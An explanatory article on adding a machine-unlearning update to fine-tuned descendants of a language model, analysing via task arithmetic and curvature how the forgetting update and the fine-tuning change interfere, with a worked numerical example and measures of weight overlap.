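# Interference between a forgetting update and a fine-tuned model's own weight changes

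## What it means to add a forgetting update to a fine-tuned model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that a chosen part of its training data no longer affects its behavior. Developers of large language models use it when someone asks them to delete private data, when a publisher disputes the use of a book, or when a model has learned something that could help a person build a weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would remove its influence, but for large models this is far too expensive to do on request. Researchers have developed cheaper methods that adjust the trained model's weights, the numbers set during training.

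Most of these procedures deal with a single model, but a widely used model also has fine-tuned versions, which are copies trained further on other data. Suppose a developer releases a general language model, and one company fine-tunes it on clinical notes and another on source code. Later the developer makes the original model forget a set of novels. This update does not change the medical and coding models, which were trained from the old weights, so either may still reproduce passages from the novels.

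Fine-tuning does not reliably remove text that a model memorized in earlier training. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports extraction attacks on code models before and after fine-tuning. StarCoder2-3B had memorized 68.55% of the software licences in the test before fine-tuning and 6.45% after it, but another category of text, which the study labels data carriers, survived much better. Fine-tuning can even expose memorized text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had memorized in earlier training.

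The developer can run an unlearning procedure once, on the original model, record how far each weight moved, and add the same movements to every descendant. Updating a descendant this way takes one addition per weight and no further training. Retraining the original model is hardly an option, since *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls even one retraining intractable for modern models, and every fine-tuning run would then have to be repeated. Running an unlearning procedure on each descendant takes less computation than retraining, but it still requires a training run per model and usually the *forget set*, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The company that owns the medical model may not have that data, and the developer has good reason not to share it if it is private or hazardous.

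### Task arithmetic and the notation

The *base model* is the original model from which the others descend, and θ0 stands for its weights, taken as one long list of numbers. A *descendant* is a model that someone has made by fine-tuning the base. Its weights are θ0 + a, where a, the *descendant's change*, is simply the descendant's weights minus those of the base. The *forgetting update* u is the weights of the unlearned base minus the weights of the original base. Adding u to the descendant at strength λ gives the *transferred model*:

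θ0 + a + λu

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) propose this operation with λ equal to 1 in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They intend it for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an interface and wants the unlearning to persist in the customers' versions.

The idea comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which defines a *task vector* as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the pretrained model it came from. Here the term covers any difference between a trained model and its starting point, so a and u are both task vectors. Adding a task vector to a model tends to give it the skill learned in fine-tuning, and subtracting the vector tends to remove that skill. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share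 of toxic generations fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the vector's direction as well as its size. In the addition experiments, image models that combined two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%.

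In those tests, the subtracted vector was subtracted from the pretrained model itself, and the added vectors all taught skills. A transferred model needs a vector that teaches and a vector that removes in the same weights. The good results for each kind of vector make it plausible that combining them works, but do not establish it.

The base model and its descendant must have the same architecture, so that every number in u has a counterpart in the descendant. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) treats weight-space arithmetic as undefined when source and target do not share a parameter space. The two models should also share a starting point. Two networks that began from different random weights may do the same job with their internal units arranged differently, in which case the thousandth weight in one does not correspond to the thousandth weight in the other. A descendant meets both conditions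 if it came from the exact version of the base on which the developer computed u.

Many descendants exist only as adapters, small pairs of matrices that the owner trains while the base stays frozen. The change to each adapted weight matrix is the scaled product of its pair, and the owner can merge this change into the full weights before adding u. If fine-tuning added new parameters, such as an output layer for classification, u has no entries for them and changes only the shared weights.

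The strength λ must also be chosen. Ilharco and colleagues use held-out validation data for this, so the claim that the method needs no data is not quite true. Someone has to test the transferred model on questions about the forgotten material and on the descendant's own task. Fixing λ at 1 avoids the search, but a strength that is right for the base may not be right for a model whose weights have since changed.

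### Where the forgetting update comes from

The most direct recipe is task arithmetic. The developer fine-tunes the base on the forget set, so that the model learns the unwanted material even better, and then subtracts the resulting weight change. If f is that change, the forgetting update is u = −cf for some positive constant c. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, the recipe should work when the task to be forgotten is irrelevant to the retained tasks or contradicts them. A variant in *Revisiting the Past* (2025) computes the forget vector from a checkpoint saved partway through training and applies it to the finished model, which is already a kind of transfer between different sets of weights.

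Negative preference optimization, or NPO, trains the model away from the forget set. Its predecessor, gradient ascent, simply reverses ordinary training and raises the model's prediction error on the unwanted text without limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon drives the model into gibberish. Their replacement has a built-in brake. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. For each example NPO minimizes

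(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating with respect to log r shows that each example pulls on the weights with strength 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the pull is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. As the answer becomes improbable the pull fades towards zero, so examples that the model has already unlearned stop pushing. With β at 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues used, the pull has dropped to about 0.18 by the time r reaches one ten-billionth. Developers usually add a second loss on a *retain set*, data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

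Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model on its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as text passes through its layers, rather than on its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick a fixed random direction and train the model so that at one chosen layer its activations on hazardous text move towards a large vector in that direction. A second term in the training loss keeps the activations on harmless text near their original values. Later layers then receive input that they cannot easily process, but only when the topic is hazardous. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing gives 25%) and accuracy on general knowledge questions from 58.1% to 57.1%.

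K-FADE, a method from McKinney and colleagues, instead uses curvature, which measures how sharply a loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a small movement δ of the weights, the change in the model's output probabilities on the retain set is roughly ½ δᵀGδ, where G is a matrix of curvatures, the Gauss-Newton version of the Hessian. K-FADE takes the gradient that increases the loss on the forget set and multiplies it by the inverse of G. This shrinks the step in directions where retain-set behaviour would change quickly and lengthens it where that behaviour would hardly change. The full G has as many rows as the model has weights, so K-FADE uses an approximation, K-FAC, that builds G layer by layer from much smaller factors. One step was enough on one benchmark, and another benchmark took eight.

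The four recipes differ widely in which weights they change. Subtraction and NPO use a loss on the model's output, so the gradient reaches every layer and u can be non-zero in any weight that the developer leaves trainable. Li and colleagues found that RMU needs to update only the chosen layer and the two before it; *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), for example, ran it on layers 5, 6 and 7. K-FADE changes only two groups of matrices in the feed-forward blocks. These matrices still make up 52% of the weights of a model such as Mistral-7B, but in the experiments on hazardous knowledge McKinney and colleagues changed them only in layers 3 to 6.

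The descendant keeps its own weights exactly wherever the forgetting update u is zero, so if u changes few weights, there are few places where u and the fine-tuning change a can both change the same weight. They can still affect each other across layers. RMU depends on how later layers respond to unusual input from an earlier one, and the descendant's later layers may differ from those the developer used to tune that input.

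### The model that the transfer should imitate

The strictest test of a forgetting update added to a fine-tuned model is whether the updated model behaves like an *ideal reference model*, which is a base model that never saw the forget set, fine-tuned in the same way on the same data. This test extends the usual definition of unlearning to fine-tuned models. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition in probabilistic form. The definition compares two distributions of models because retraining with different random seeds gives slightly different weights. For any set of possible outcomes, the probability under unlearning may be at most e^ε times the probability under retraining, plus a small δ, and the same bound must hold with the two probabilities swapped.

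The reference model may answer some forget-set questions correctly because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, a retrained model can infer some answers from other data. If the clinical notes used to train the medical model repeat some of the deleted material, the reference model will also have learned that material from the notes, and a transferred model that retains it has not failed by this standard. A developer who wants the knowledge gone from every descendant, whatever its source, needs a different standard.

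Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for one such stronger demand, removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only examples of it. They call the removal of particular examples "untraining". A weaker aim, which McKinney and colleagues call output suppression, is to make certain outputs improbable while changing other outputs as little as possible, without reference to what a retrained model would do. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the term "machine unlearning", objects that much recent work on language models claims to make a model forget but does not match the guarantee that retraining would give. This gap matters in practice because, as *TULIP* (2026) notes, methods that penalize a model's responses can change those responses and leave the underlying information recoverable. This is a worry for a transferred model, because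 if u only blocks one way of producing an answer, the descendant's fine-tuning may have created another.

Three benchmarks supply most of the measurements. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge of biology, computer security and chemistry that borders on weapons knowledge. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, on which a well-unlearned model should score near chance. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the main score for forgetting comes from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on those authors. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its six criteria include verbatim recall, factual recall,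 signs that a text was in the training data, and performance on the material the model should keep.

The benchmarks differ in what they can establish. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) observes that TOFU and MUSE first inject the knowledge by fine-tuning, whereas WMDP works on off-the-shelf models. Injection makes it practical to build a reference model, since the experimenter only has to repeat a short fine-tuning run without the forget set. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) builds such a reference with the same base, settings and random seed, but acknowledges that it provides no information about what the base learned in pretraining. WMDP is closer to the developer's real problem, in which the unwanted knowledge is mixed into the whole of pretraining. However, nobody has a version of Zephyr pretrained without the virology papers to compare against, so a low WMDP score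 by itself shows only that the knowledge is suppressed.

### Two ways to fail, and two orders of operation

A transfer can fail if the medical model still produces the novels after the forgetting update is added, even though the unlearned base model no longer does. It can also fail if the medical model forgets the novels but becomes worse at medicine. Raising λ would normally reduce the first problem and worsen the second. Merging rules such as TIES and DARE, which drop or rescale parts of the task vectors before adding them, are meant to reduce this conflict without relying on λ alone.

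A fine-tuned model can lose skills even when a and u don't collide, because the update may already be harmful on the base model. Lee and colleagues found that NPO and task-vector subtraction were among the most effective methods at removing memorized text, but that both sharply reduced the base model's usefulness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, despite its good average scores, removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. Adding such an update to a medical or coding model would cause the same loss, even if fine-tuning had changed none of the weights that u changes.

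The developer adds u to a descendant that already exists. Much of the published evidence concerns the reverse order, in which researchers unlearn the base and then fine-tune the unlearned model. That gives weights θ0 + u + a′, where a′ is the change that fine-tuning makes when it starts from θ0 + u. If a′ were equal to a, both orders would end at the same weights for λ = 1. In general they are not equal, because training starts from different weights and follows different gradients.

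In the reverse order, when fine-tuning follows unlearning, the forgotten content often returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies unlearned models that recover this content after fine-tuning on harmless data, which ideally would not happen in a model retrained without the forget set. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr models for only 200 steps, and nearly all of the hazardous biology performance returned. For models unlearned with the older methods, even training on Wikipedia text was enough. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) analyses the problem using task vectors and reports that the unlearning direction pointed against the fine-tuning direction. A method designed to withstand later training preserved its unlearning direction better than NPO did.

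These results apply only partly to the developer's case. When fine-tuning starts from an unlearned model, every training step acts on weights that already contain u and can undo it. An existing descendant acquired its change a before u existed, so a can oppose u only through structure the two tasks happen to share. McKinney and colleagues found that adding the update after fine-tuning lowered hazardous-knowledge scores again. Fine-tuning an unlearned model also repairs much of the harm u does to the skill, because the skill is trained on the altered weights. A model that receives u after fine-tuning has no further training to repair that harm. Results from models that were unlearned first therefore probably underestimate how well the forgetting will hold in the developer's case and overestimate how much of the skill will survive.

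## How two sets of weight changes collide

A transfer can fail through lost skill or weak forgetting. Both failures are easier to analyse if we approximate each loss by its gradient (its slope at the current weights) and its curvature.

### Damage to the skill

Let L_S be the descendant's loss on its own task, for example the medical model's prediction error on clinical notes. The transfer starts at the descendant's weights, θ0 + a, and moves them by λu. To second order, the skill loss changes by

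λ∇L_S·u + (λ²/2) uᵀH_S u

where ∇L_S is the gradient and H_S is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures, both at the descendant's weights. The first term is the slope in the direction of u multiplied by the distance moved. The second grows with the square of the distance, and is large when u points in directions where the skill loss rises sharply.

Fine-tuning reduces the loss until its gradient is small, so for a well-trained descendant the first term almost vanishes. The second term contains u but not a, and reversing every sign in u would leave it unchanged. Once fine-tuning has set a weight to its best value, increasing that weight by 0.3 adds as much loss as decreasing it by 0.3, whichever way fine-tuning moved it. So a sign conflict, in which a and u push a weight in opposite directions, does not by itself make the damage worse, and matching signs do not reduce it.

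Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, proves a version of this result with explicit error terms. The added loss is at most the curvature term plus two corrections. The first accounts for any slope remaining after training and grows in proportion to the length of λu. The second accounts for the error of the quadratic approximation and grows with the cube of that length. The first therefore matters most for very small updates, and the second for very large ones.

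Alignment between a and u does matter if a merge also shrinks a, as happens when two models are averaged. If the merge keeps only a fraction s of the descendant's change, the model loses (1 − s)a while gaining λu, which adds the term −(1 − s)λ aᵀH_S u to the skill loss. This term is positive when a and u oppose each other, because u then undoes more of a. Moayedikia suggests, as a heuristic reading, that merging rules which resolve sign conflicts, such as TIES, act on this term. A plain transfer keeps all of a, so the term is zero.

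The leftover slope is not always negligible. If an owner stops fine-tuning early, a slope remains, and an update that happens to continue the training would improve the skill. Training with a penalty on distance from the base also stops short of the skill's optimum. In Moayedikia's experiments on a small exact model, the first-order term dominated when this penalty was strong. Training an adapter removes the slope only for the weight changes that the adapter can express, but u can move the weights in any direction, so a descendant can look fully trained and still have a slope along u.

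The expected damage depends on the length and direction of u. *USA* (2026), a study of training language agents that can be merged, gives the cruder estimate used in standard analyses, which is half the largest curvature times the squared length of the weight change. This treats the whole change as if it lay along the most sensitive direction. In trained networks, a few directions have large curvature and most have almost none. This fits with what Ilharco and colleagues observed, that a random vector as long as a task vector had almost no effect. However, a forgetting update is not random, and may well have a larger share of its length in the sensitive directions than a random vector does.

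The practical evidence for weighting by curvature is weaker than the theoretical case. When Moayedikia merged small transformers, using three random seeds, the curvature-weighted measure correlated with the damage, but no more strongly than the unweighted length of the displacement did.

K-FADE, the unlearning method that uses curvature, is already designed to keep uᵀGu small, but for the base model and its retain set. McKinney and colleagues compare the model's outputs before and after the update. The difference starts at zero and cannot be negative, so it has no first-order term and only curvature matters. The descendant's skill gets the same protection only if it is sensitive in the same directions as the retain set. Moayedikia needs a similar assumption for some results and notes that it can fail if fine-tuning makes the model sensitive in a direction that was flat at the base. This would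 be especially bad for K-FADE, which takes its longest steps where the base is flat.

The base model's curvature may still be a useful guide. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (Mahdavinia, 2025) found substantial overlap in curvature between language models fine-tuned for mathematics, code, instruction following and knowledge recall. If such different skills are sensitive to weight changes in similar directions, a general retain set may cover many of those directions. But the paper compared fine-tuned models with one another, and a narrow skill could still have sensitive directions of its own.

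### Offset and interaction in the forgetting

Let L_F be the model's loss on the forget set, so that a higher L_F means more forgetting. Here the natural starting point is the base, because the developer knows what u did there and wants to know whether it does the same in the descendant. Two quantities need separating:

offset = L_F(θ0 + a) − L_F(θ0)

interaction = [L_F(θ0 + a + λu) − L_F(θ0 + a)] − [L_F(θ0 + λu) − L_F(θ0)]

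The offset is what fine-tuning does to the forget loss by itself, with no forgetting update involved. The interaction is the effect of the update on the descendant minus its effect on the base. Expanding each loss around θ0 cancels every term that contains only a or only u, and to second order leaves

interaction ≈ λ aᵀH_F u

where H_F is the Hessian of the forget loss at the base.

Here the direction of a relative to u does matter. If the two changes oppose each other in directions where the forget loss curves upwards, the interaction is negative, and the update raises the forget loss by less in the descendant than it did in the base. If they point the same way in those directions, the update raises it by more. If they lie in directions that the curvature does not connect, the interaction is close to zero, however large they are.

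The offset can have either sign. Fine-tuning on unrelated data often erases some memorized text, as it did with the software licences in StarCoder2-3B, which helps the developer. Fine-tuning on data that repeats or resembles the forget set has the opposite effect. A tester who compares only the transferred model with the unlearned base sees the offset and the interaction added together, and may blame a failed transfer for something fine-tuning did on its own. Separating the offset from the interaction requires scores for four models: the base, the unlearned base, the descendant and the transferred model.

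### A worked example with four weights

This example uses a model with four weights, all zero in the base. Fine-tuning changes them by a = (0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.1), and the developer then adds the forgetting update u = (−0.6, −0.3, 0.5, 0) with λ = 1. The skill loss is exactly quadratic, with its minimum at the fine-tuned weights. Its curvatures along the four weights are 2, 1, 0 and 1, so the third weight has no effect on the skill. The memory score is the first weight minus the third, and a lower score means more forgetting.

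| Model | Weights | Skill loss above its minimum | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.725 | 0 |
| Unlearned base | (−0.6, −0.3, 0.5, 0) | 1.970 | −1.1 |
| Descendant | (0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Transferred model | (0.2, −0.7, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.405 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning lowered the skill loss by ½(2 × 0.8² + 1 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.1²) = 0.725. The forgetting update raises it by ½(2 × 0.6² + 1 × 0.3²) = 0.405, so the transferred model loses 56% of what fine-tuning gained. The first weight, where a and u have opposite signs, accounts for 0.36 of this increase. The second accounts for the other 0.045, even though a and u both lower it, because fine-tuning had already brought it to the right value and the update lowers it further. The third weight moves by 0.5 without raising the skill loss.

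The change to the first weight does so much damage because u moves that weight a long way and the skill is sensitive to it. The weight's sign conflict doesn't contribute, since the damage to the skill would be exactly the same if u raised the weight by 0.6 instead of lowering it. The forgetting would then fail, however, because the transferred model's memory score would be 0.9.

The update lowers the memory score by 1.1 in both models, from 0 to −1.1 in the base and from 0.8 to −0.3 in the descendant. The interaction is therefore zero, and the update has its full effect. The descendant still scores higher than the unlearned base because fine-tuning had already raised its score by 0.8. Anyone who looks only at final scores will miss most of the forgetting because of this offset.

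A stronger update could make up for the offset, but it would do more damage to the skill. The transferred model's score is 0.8 − 1.1λ, while the skill loss rises by 0.405λ². Matching the unlearned base's score of −1.1 requires a λ of about 1.73, which raises the skill loss by about 1.21. This is more than the whole gain from fine-tuning, so the descendant would be worse at its own task than the original base.

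The interaction is zero here because the memory score is a linear function of the weights. If we add curvature by adding half the square of the first weight to the score, the update lowers the score by 0.92 in the base and by 1.40 in the descendant. The difference between these two changes, −0.48, is exactly aᵀHu, which for this score is 0.8 × (−0.6). If we subtract that term instead, the drops are 1.28 and 0.80, so the update is weaker in the descendant. The transferred model's final score is nearly the same in both versions (−0.28 and −0.32), so it is not enough on its own to show whether the update kept its strength.

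The table also shows that testing the update on the base can mislead. On the base, u raises the skill loss by 1.245, three times as much as on the descendant, because there it moves the first weight away from the value the skill requires. An update in the same direction as a would mislead in the opposite way, improving the base at the skill but harming the descendant, which has already made that improvement.

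### The least damaging way to forget

The developer's update in the example is wasteful from the skill's point of view. It gets 0.6 of its 1.1 points of forgetting from the first weight, which the skill needs, when the third weight could have supplied all of it for nothing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, work out the general rule for image models that perform several tasks with shared weights. Among all small updates that raise the forget loss by the same first-order amount, the one that does least harm to the retain loss is proportional to

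H_r⁻¹∇L_F

where H_r is the Hessian of the retain loss. K-FADE corrects for curvature in the same way. Following the plain forget gradient is generally worse, unless that gradient happens to be an eigenvector of H_r, a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks.

To minimize the damage to a particular descendant's skill, the developer would replace H_r with H_S. In the four-weight example, this puts the entire update on the third weight. (The proposition requires positive curvature in every direction, so strictly this is the limit as the third curvature shrinks to zero.) But the developer usually computes a single u for all descendants, before seeing any of them.

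Huang and colleagues also prove that some change in retained behaviour is unavoidable. Their theorem compares the original model with one that has retrained without the forget set. If ρ is the size of the forget set divided by the size of the retain set, the loss on a retained example with gradient ∇ℓ changes by approximately

ρ ∇ℓᵀH_r⁻¹∇L_F

with all derivatives at the retrained weights. The retained example and the forget set affect each other through the inverse curvature even when their gradients are at right angles. The change can be positive or negative, and it occurs under perfect unlearning. A small loss of skill after a transfer is therefore not always a fault of the update, because a base that had never seen the forget set might have been a slightly worse starting point for that skill too.

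### When the approximation fails

These formulas describe small weight changes, and task vectors can be too large for them to apply. In *Task Arithmetic in Trust Region*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the first-order part by merging eight fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP ViT-B/32. They used the gradient at the pretrained weights to predict which components of each task vector would raise the other tasks' losses and which would lower them. The gradient was an unreliable guide, since a merge that favoured the components predicted to lower the losses reached an average accuracy of only 39.1%, below the pretrained model's 48.0%. Favouring the components predicted to raise them gave 32.3%.

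Sun and colleagues attribute this to overshoot. Their plots of the loss show that the downhill components start in the right direction, then pass the lowest point and climb the other side. The second-order term captures this effect, and the second weight in the worked example is a small example of it.

Their remedy is to leave out the weights for which the product of one task's gradient and another task's change is large in absolute value. Leaving out less than 1% of the weights was enough to raise average accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 69.1% for plain addition. They average the absolute gradients of single examples so that opposite gradients do not cancel. This average can be large even where the overall slope is zero, so it is closer to a measure of sensitivity than to a slope. The experiment merged skills in image models and did not involve forgetting, so it supports the general point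 about distance but does not give a safe length for u.

The quadratic approximation also has limits. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) applied ordinary task vectors to a version of CLIP whose outputs depend strictly linearly on the weights. On ViT-B/32, accuracy after adding eight task vectors was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary model. The real model's outputs are therefore appreciably nonlinear over the distance that normal fine-tuning covers, and curvature measured at one end of the path may be wrong at the other. The approximation is probably even less accurate for forgetting updates that drive the model far from its usual behaviour, as RMU does on hazardous text, at least for the forget loss.

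Testing several values of λ is an easy way to check whether the quadratic term dominates. If it does, doubling λ should quadruple the damage to the skill. A factor nearer two suggests leftover slope, and a factor well above four suggests that the update has gone beyond the range where the approximation holds.

### Why inputs matter as well as weights

The example so far has treated each weight separately, but a network combines its weights with its inputs. A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights. If U is the forgetting update's change to this matrix, the transfer changes the layer's output by λUx. An update can therefore alter every weight in the layer and leave a skill intact if Ux is close to zero for the inputs the layer receives when the model uses that skill.

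Suppose a unit has two weights, and its input is always (1, 1) when the model uses the skill. Changing the weights by (0.5, −0.5) has no effect on the output, because the two changes cancel. Changing them by (0.5, 0.5) shifts the output by 1. Both updates make equally large changes to the same weights, so a count of overlapping weights is the same for both. The curvatures for single weights don't show the difference either, because it comes from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which measure how weights act together.

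*Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines the interference in a linear layer as the average squared length of Ux over the task's inputs. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) connects this to curvature by studying how far a model's final-layer activations on one task drift when the task vector for another is added. For a model that is linear in its weights, the drift is λ²uᵀGu, where G is a Gauss-Newton matrix computed on the first task's data. The first task's own vector cancels out, so this drift, like the damage to the skill, does not depend on alignment.

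For a single layer, K-FAC approximates G with two smaller matrices. One contains the average products of the layer's inputs, and the other describes how sensitive the final output is to the layer's output. An update does damage when it responds to common inputs and shifts the layer's output in a way that later layers pass on. But K-FAC treats the layers as independent, so it leaves out damage caused when a change in one layer alters the inputs to another.

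The inputs also leave a trace in the task vectors themselves. In a linear layer, the gradient for one unit's weights is an error signal multiplied by the input. Gradient descent adds up many such products, so the total change to that unit's weights is approximately a weighted sum of the inputs it saw in training:

change ≈ c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_N x_N

Cheng and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation is small when the learning rate is low and training is short, because the layer's input for a given example then hardly changes during training.

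If x₁ to x_N are the unit's inputs on the forget set, a forgetting update computed by gradient descent changes the unit's response to a new input x by c₁(x₁·x) + … + c_N(x_N·x). The update therefore strongly affects skills whose inputs resemble those of the forget set and has no effect on skills whose inputs are at right angles to them. Removing virology should thus be riskier for a medical model than for a coding model. If the unlearning procedure also trains on a retain set, the sum includes that set's inputs too. K-FADE multiplies the sum by the inverse of the retain set's input matrix, which reduces the update's effect on inputs that are common in ordinary text.

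The same result suggests a test that needs no data. If the matrix A is the descendant's change in a layer, its rows should be roughly combinations of the skill's inputs, so the size of UAᵀ can stand in for the size of Ux. Cheng and colleagues prove that the interference is at most a multiple of ‖UAᵀ‖² plus a multiple of ‖U‖². This test compares whole rows of weights, whereas a check for sign conflicts compares individual weights.

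The approximation is rougher in practice than the theorem suggests. Cheng and colleagues compared the layer inputs of pretrained and fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models and called them consistent because one minus the cosine similarity was below 0.4 in most layers. A value of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. Their derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the weight change is no longer an exact sum of inputs. Crisostomi (2026), in the thesis *Model Merging*, similarly interprets task vectors as approximate gradients, which are exact for a single epoch of gradient descent. Longer fine-tuning runs should fit either description less well.

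### Weight disentanglement

If a and u affected entirely separate inputs, they could not collide. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement. For a transfer it requires that

- on the skill's inputs, the transferred model behaves like the descendant, θ0 + a
- on the forget set's inputs, it behaves like the unlearned base, θ0 + λu
- on all other inputs, it behaves like the original base, θ0

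This test requires both the interaction and the offset to be zero, because fine-tuning must have no effect on the forget set's inputs. In the four-weight example, the memory score has no interaction but still fails because fine-tuning raised it by 0.8.

Real models only partly have this property. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often a model with two task vectors gave a different answer from a model with only the relevant one. For CLIP ViT-B/32, disagreements were rare close to the pretrained weights and became more frequent once the strengths of both vectors exceeded 1. Pretraining appears to create the separation. When they fine-tuned randomly initialized copies of the same network, single-task accuracy averaged 48.5%, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, close to the untrained network's 5.3%. Larger pretrained models were better disentangled.

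They also tested subtraction, which is closer to forgetting, while requiring the model to keep about 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark. Subtracting a task's vector lowered accuracy on that unwanted task from 48.4% to 24.0% on ViT-B/32 and from 64.4% to 18.0% on the larger ViT-L/14. With task vectors from a linearized model, accuracy fell further, to 10.9% and 7.9%. Linearized training is of limited use to a developer whose customers have already fine-tuned their models in the ordinary way, because the developer could use it to compute u but not a.

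A right angle between a and u is only weak evidence that the two changes are disentangled. Disentangled task vectors do tend to be at right angles to each other, and *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) traces both properties to a common cause. It proposes a training penalty that encourages right angles in order to promote disentanglement. But in the two-weight example above, a descendant's change of (0.5, −0.5) is at right angles to an update of (0.5, 0.5), and the update still shifts the skill's output by 1.

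The definition of disentanglement also assumes that the two tasks share no inputs. But a medical model must answer questions about viruses, and some of those questions will resemble the virology that the developer wants to remove. The definition does not specify how the model should respond to them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, analyse a one-layer transformer with weights θ0 + a + λt, where a is the weight change for the first task and t is the task vector for a second one. A negative λ subtracts the second task. Let α be the correlation between the patterns that determine the labels in the two tasks. If α is zero or negative, some values of λ leave the model good at the first task and bad at the second. If α is positive, this is possible only when α is small, so subtracting t cannot make the model lose the second task and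 keep the first when the two are very alike.

Their experiment had a vision transformer judge whether digits were odd or even, with colours that hinted at the answer. They chose the λ that gave the largest gap between the two tasks:

| Relation of the second task to the first | Best λ | Accuracy on the first task | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% |
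| Aligned | 0 | 95.20% | 90.51% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% |

These results agree with the theorem but are weaker evidence about forgetting than they appear. In the first task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. A model that had learned only to call red digits odd would score about 50%, 90% and 5% on the three versions of the second task, almost exactly the scores in the table. The offset from fine-tuning on the first task could therefore account for nearly all the apparent forgetting, with little contribution from the subtraction.

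The theorem has the same limitation. Its starting model has random weights and has never learned the second task, so for irrelevant tasks even λ = 0 counts as successful unlearning. A developer's base model has learned the forget set, and u has to remove what it learned. The warning about aligned tasks applies more directly. For aligned tasks, the best strength was zero, and the 90.51% accuracy on the second task came entirely from fine-tuning on the first.

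## How overlap and sign conflicts are measured

Anyone who has both sets of weights can compare a and u without data and without running either model. This comparison measures how much the two changes overlap or oppose each other in the weights. Whether that matters depends on the model's inputs, as the two-weight example showed, so the measurements need to be checked against what the models do.

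### Cosine similarity, sign conflict and coherence

The usual starting point is the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

cosine = a·u / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

The cosine between the two weight changes, a and u, is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their interaction in forgetting is roughly λaᵀH_F u, where H_F is the Hessian of the forget loss. This is proportional to a·u only if the forget loss curves equally in every direction. Real losses do not, so the interaction can be large even when the cosine is near zero. The cosine also ignores the lengths of the changes, which affect the damage to the skill.

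Random vectors with billions of entries are almost always nearly at right angles, so a small cosine has to be compared with a baseline. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on tasks in simulated apps, one copy on easy tasks and the other on harder ones. Their task vectors had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for random adapters of the same shape and about 0.8 for two checkpoints from a single training run. A cosine of 0.10, an angle of about 84 degrees, can therefore reflect a slight but real resemblance.

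Sign conflict is simpler to count. Let M be the set of weights that both a and u change by more than some small threshold. Then

conflict rate = (weights in M with aᵢuᵢ < 0) / (weights in M)

Two unrelated changes have opposite signs on about half their weights by chance, so a raw conflict rate near 50% is not evidence of unusual conflict. In *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization*, Moayedikia and Troncoso (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model, on four tasks from GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests. All six pairs of tasks had conflict rates between 43% and 45%. Conflicts were as common between two tasks that both compare the meanings of sentences as between a grammar task and a question-answering task.

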